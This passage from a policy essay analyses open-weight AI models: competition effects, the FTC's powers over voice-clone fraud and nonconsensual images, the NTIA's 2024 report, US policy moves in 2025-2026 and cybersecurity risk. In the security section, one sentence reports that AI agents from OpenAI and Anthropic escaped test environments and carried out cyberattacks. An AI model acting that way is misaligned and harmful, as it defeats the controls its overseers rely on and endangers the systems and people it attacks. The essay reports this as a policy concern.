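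This protection weakens as the old model falls behind. After several more versions, the improvement might be worth $5, and the developer could charge $8 if the old weights were the start-up's only alternative. The start-up would then depend more on rival developers for protection. If another open-weight model is as good as the newest version and also costs $3, the start-up will leave at any price above $6, because switching costs it another $3. The damage is therefore greatest if most of the leading open developers close at about the same time, and much smaller if one closes while others stay open.

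The NTIA's report also discussed how open weights can make a market look more competitive than it is. Many companies may offer models while a few still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, was available through seven API platforms on its first day. Customers benefit somewhat because the platforms can compete on price and speed, but all seven sell the same model, and Meta alone decides whether to publish the next one.

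### Fraud, sexual images and the FTC's powers

The staff had warned of spam and scams. Khan gave more specific examples, saying that criminals were already cloning voices to defraud people and creating sexual images of adults and children without their consent.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that offenders were making such images with freely available models on their own computers. No provider could see or refuse their requests. According to the NTIA's chapter on public safety, the company running a closed model can screen what users send to it and add safety training when customers fine-tune it, but these methods do not reliably work once the weights are public.

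Closed models do not prevent such abuse either. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The maker of the recording had used a closed service from ElevenLabs, which later suspended the account. There would have been no account to suspend if the maker had used downloaded weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that easy-to-use interfaces can make both open and closed models more accessible to criminals with few technical skills. Enforcers can therefore take action against a company that turns a model into a simple app for making sexual images, even when the model's weights are public.

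The FTC can clearly act against a scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a woman's grandson and ask for bail money. The call meets the test for deception because the claim is false, a reasonable person could believe it, and it affects her decision to pay. It is also legally unfair because she loses a substantial sum, she could not reasonably have avoided the loss, and the fraud has no benefits that outweigh it. In 2015 the FTC also used its unfairness power against the operator of a website that published women's nude photographs without their consent.

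A case against the developer of the voice model would be much harder. The developer told the grandmother nothing, so there would usually be no deception. The FTC could argue that releasing the model without reasonable safeguards was unfair, but it would have to show that the injury outweighed the benefits to consumers and competition. The developer could defend itself with the staff's own argument, pointing to the lower prices and new products that its weights had made possible.

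### Whether existing law is enough

Jung, the TechFreedom lawyer, preferred the FTC's existing powers to new laws because the existing powers are "time-tested" and come with checks and balances that protect consumers without blocking useful technology. Another advantage is that these powers apply to what someone did with a model, so they treat a hospital and a scammer differently even if both use the same weights.

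Jung contrasted this with California's SB 1047, which he wrongly described as a licensing scheme. The bill would have created a new state office, but developers would not have needed its approval to release a model. He also said the bill would severely punish well-meaning entrepreneurs for other people's misuse, which is mostly wrong. Developers would have faced penalties for breaking the bill's safety rules, not for someone else's misuse alone. The bill covered both open and closed models, and it mainly applied to those that cost more than $100 million to train, which few entrepreneurs can afford.

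Jung had a point about the burden on open developers. The bill would have made them guard against harm from modified copies of their models, which is difficult when anyone can modify the weights. But the comparison with the FTC is misleading. The bill, which would not have stopped voice-cloning scams, dealt with mass casualties and other disasters, such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The FTC's powers over scams are not designed to prevent such disasters.

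Congress has since decided that existing law was not enough, even for consumer harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces. The law covers images once they are posted and does not restrict the release of model weights.

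The FTC usually acts after the harm, and public weights make some of its remedies less effective. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Such an order works when the company has the only copy, but if a developer has published the weights, thousands of other people may still have the file after the FTC makes the developer delete its copy and take down the download page.

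Testing before release could prevent some harms that enforcement comes too late to stop. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that OpenAI did this without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The FTC's general powers over unfair and deceptive practices do not expressly require developers to test models before publishing their weights.

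## The NTIA report and the US dispute over restricting open weights

The NTIA, not the FTC staff, had to advise on whether the government should stop developers from publishing weights. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The order used this term for models that have at least tens of billions of weights and perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples in the order included helping non-experts build biological weapons and automating cyberattacks.

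The NTIA collected the 332 comments and held two public events before publishing its report on 30 July 2024. One chapter covers competition, innovation and research, and others cover public safety, geopolitics and harm to society. In the competition chapter, the NTIA warned that companies can use openness to entrench themselves by setting standards and benefiting from outsiders' unpaid work, and just after that it quoted the FTC post (endnote 178). It treated the staff's point about open-source software as one consideration among many.

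The FTC staff had asked how openness affects markets. The NTIA had to weigh any market benefit against other risks, for example the chance that a hostile country's army would use American weights to get around US limits on chip exports. The two questions are hard to separate, because a developer that releases its weights cannot later cut off access to them, whether the user is a start-up or an army. The NTIA also had a geopolitical reason to favour openness, since countries that can use American open models have less need of models from America's rivals.

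### How marginal risk changes the answer

The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with public weights than with a closed model.
2. The risk is greater with dual-use foundation models than with smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
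3. Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

People can make fake recordings of politicians with closed models as well as open-weight ones, as the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire showed. This weakens the case for restricting weights to prevent such recordings. The NTIA concluded that the open models of 2024 might not make the problem much worse.

The NTIA reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models did add to the risk, partly because the volume of images could overwhelm police and online platforms. Someone can fine-tune an open model on a few photographs and then make as many images as they like, with no provider to refuse. Restricting dual-use models would still not have helped much. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the image models that offenders used, has only 860 million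 weights, far below the order's threshold, and its weights were already public.

The NTIA acknowledged a weakness in the method. Most research covers models that developers have already released, so evidence for a restriction may arrive too late to recall the weights. Another weakness is that if developers publish a slightly more dangerous model every few months, each release may add little risk compared with the previous one, even though the total increase is large. The NTIA did say that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

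### No restriction for now

The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A fact sheet from the NTIA (2024) used more enthusiastic language, describing the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

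The NTIA report argued against restricting open weights immediately because restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had held for software.

The NTIA proposed a three-step programme instead of restrictions. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and a set of indicators for each risk. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds it had set in advance. If the risks of open weights clearly outweighed the benefits, it would restrict access to models or take other action.

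A template in an appendix illustrates this with weapons. Officials would estimate how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could do it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, the template suggests restricting the materials. If an average person could do it even though the law already tightly controls the materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models.

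The programme also called for officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, so they would know how long they had to respond. The NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### From President Biden to President Trump

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but he did not reverse the policy on open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to publish weights to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued, as the FTC staff or Khan had, that open models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider and let users keep sensitive data to themselves. The plan added that American open models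 could become global standards, much as the NTIA had hoped.

Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, backed open models that September, provided they were "truly open" and the openness was "done correctly", Bloomberg Law reported. These qualifications matter for licences like Meta's, which give start-ups the model but set some conditions on its use. Neither Slater's speech nor the Action Plan created a right to open models or required anyone to release one.

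### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA and 24 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against restricting open models. They argued that open weights create competition among model developers and in cloud computing, chips, applications and services. They also said customers could avoid being locked into one provider. The evidence on prices and hosting supports much of this, but the claim about chips is doubtful because NVIDIA's revenue has grown so fast alongside the use of open models.

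The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

None of the original 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). They included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software companies and venture funds. Many of them gain when models become cheaper. Cheap models help a chipmaker roughly as cheap petrol helps a carmaker, and they lower costs for a software company that builds on models.

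The list of signatories later grew to about 270 names, including Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed frontier models. Their support makes the letter harder to dismiss as lobbying against the closed developers. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter contains no request that anyone publish weights, and both companies already publish some smaller models.

Anthropic is not on the longer list, possibly because the letter defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The signatories do distinguish this from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which is close to what Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs of doing.

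### The proposed ban on Chinese models

In 2024 the NTIA worried about China using American model weights. It noted that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Two years later the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and the US government was considering whether to stop Americans from using them.

In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list restricts exports to a company, so listing DeepSeek could make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not in itself forbid an American start-up to download DeepSeek's weights.

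The government had still not imposed a general ban by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had also not blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers over the distillation accusations. Its narrower response included limits on government purchases and support for American open models, according to Zhou. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Those rules could make it harder for Chinese labs to train models, but they do not stop Americans from downloading the labs' models. The ban therefore appears to have still been only a proposal in early December 2026.

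A ban would probably raise some prices. In the earlier example, a closed seller could charge the start-up up to $6 per million tokens, because hosts sold an equally good open-weight model at $3 and switching to it would cost another $3. If that model were Chinese and a ban removed it, the start-up might have to fall back on an American one. If the American model had the same price and switching cost but was worth $2 less to the start-up, the closed seller could charge up to $8. This concern is realistic, because by Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one in December. American developers might catch up faster with the extra customers, but the start-up would pay more in the meantime.

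The security benefit of a ban depends on the threat. A ban could keep American banks and hospitals from using a Chinese model with a hidden flaw, because they would obey it. It would do little against criminals, who could keep using copies they had already downloaded or get new ones from abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at certain chokepoints. The November rules on chips and servers target one plausible chokepoint, the computing power needed to train the next model.

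### The exemption for American open models

The administration was more lenient with American open models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Citing three unnamed people, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models.

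Other reports from August were compatible with this account but made the exemption sound less permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US media, said that only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities would go through the voluntary tests at first, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The exemption is therefore known only from what unnamed people told reporters in August, and it is unclear whether it still applied in December.

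The exemption fits only part of the NTIA's advice. The NTIA had recommended testing closed models partly because they show what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If open models lag by several months, tests of closed models give the government some warning. But the NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights became public. The exemption would be most dangerous if a developer released an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, because the government would have no warning from earlier tests.

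### The security case for limits

In 2024, the NTIA thought the marginal cybersecurity risk of open weights was unclear, because attackers could already find free hacking tools online and might not bother to adapt AI models. That reasoning is much weaker now. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The companies could respond by restricting their models, which a developer that had published equally capable weights could not do.

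Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, which is roughly how long policymakers have to prepare after a closed model gains a new ability. If a closed model learned to break into a common type of hospital software in January, for example, attackers might be able to download a model with a similar ability by August. Hospitals would have until then to find and fix the flaws, perhaps using the closed model themselves. Six months may be enough for a company that updates its software every week, but hospitals often run old equipment that is difficult to update.

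In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within as little as six months AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet. If Amodei were right about closed models and open models continued to lag behind them by the same amount, people could download a model with that ability as early as autumn 2027. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but that does not make the warning wrong.

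The companies behind the July letter answered this kind of argument by saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is true, but most defenders can use closed models, which are more capable than open ones. Open weights are most useful to defenders who cannot send sensitive code to an outside company, or whose requests a closed provider refuses because they look like attacks.

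A stronger objection to US limits is that they would not apply to Chinese labs. If Moonshot has already published a better model, stopping an American company from publishing a weaker one probably prevents little harm, as the NTIA's method implies. The case for a limit is much stronger for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already public. Such a limit would do little to reduce competition today, because the best American open-weight models are behind the best Chinese ones. It could reduce competition substantially if American developers caught up, since it would then apply to the models that put the most pressure on closed sellers' prices.

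### The FTC in 2026

The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, shares some of the staff's worries about powerful incumbents. In September 2026 Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Ferguson responded a week later at Georgetown University, without naming Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his view that AI companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy. The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

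Ferguson did not connect this to open weights in the remarks that Godoy reported. But if closed developers agreed to slow down together, customers could still turn to open-weight developers outside the agreement, which would limit any rise in prices. Those developers would also catch up, which would give the companies in the agreement a reason to ask the government to restrict them too. The safety argument for a slowdown also supports restricting open-weight developers, because a slowdown achieves less if outsiders soon publish equally dangerous models.

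On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also looking into METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they expected the FTC to demand information within weeks. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

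The FTC does not appear to have taken a new position on open weights since it removed the staff's post. Ferguson's remarks were about antitrust exemptions, and the investigation is about consumer harm. The investigation could still affect open-weight developers if it led the FTC to treat releasing a poorly tested model as an unfair practice. Developers would then have a strong reason to test their models before publishing the weights.
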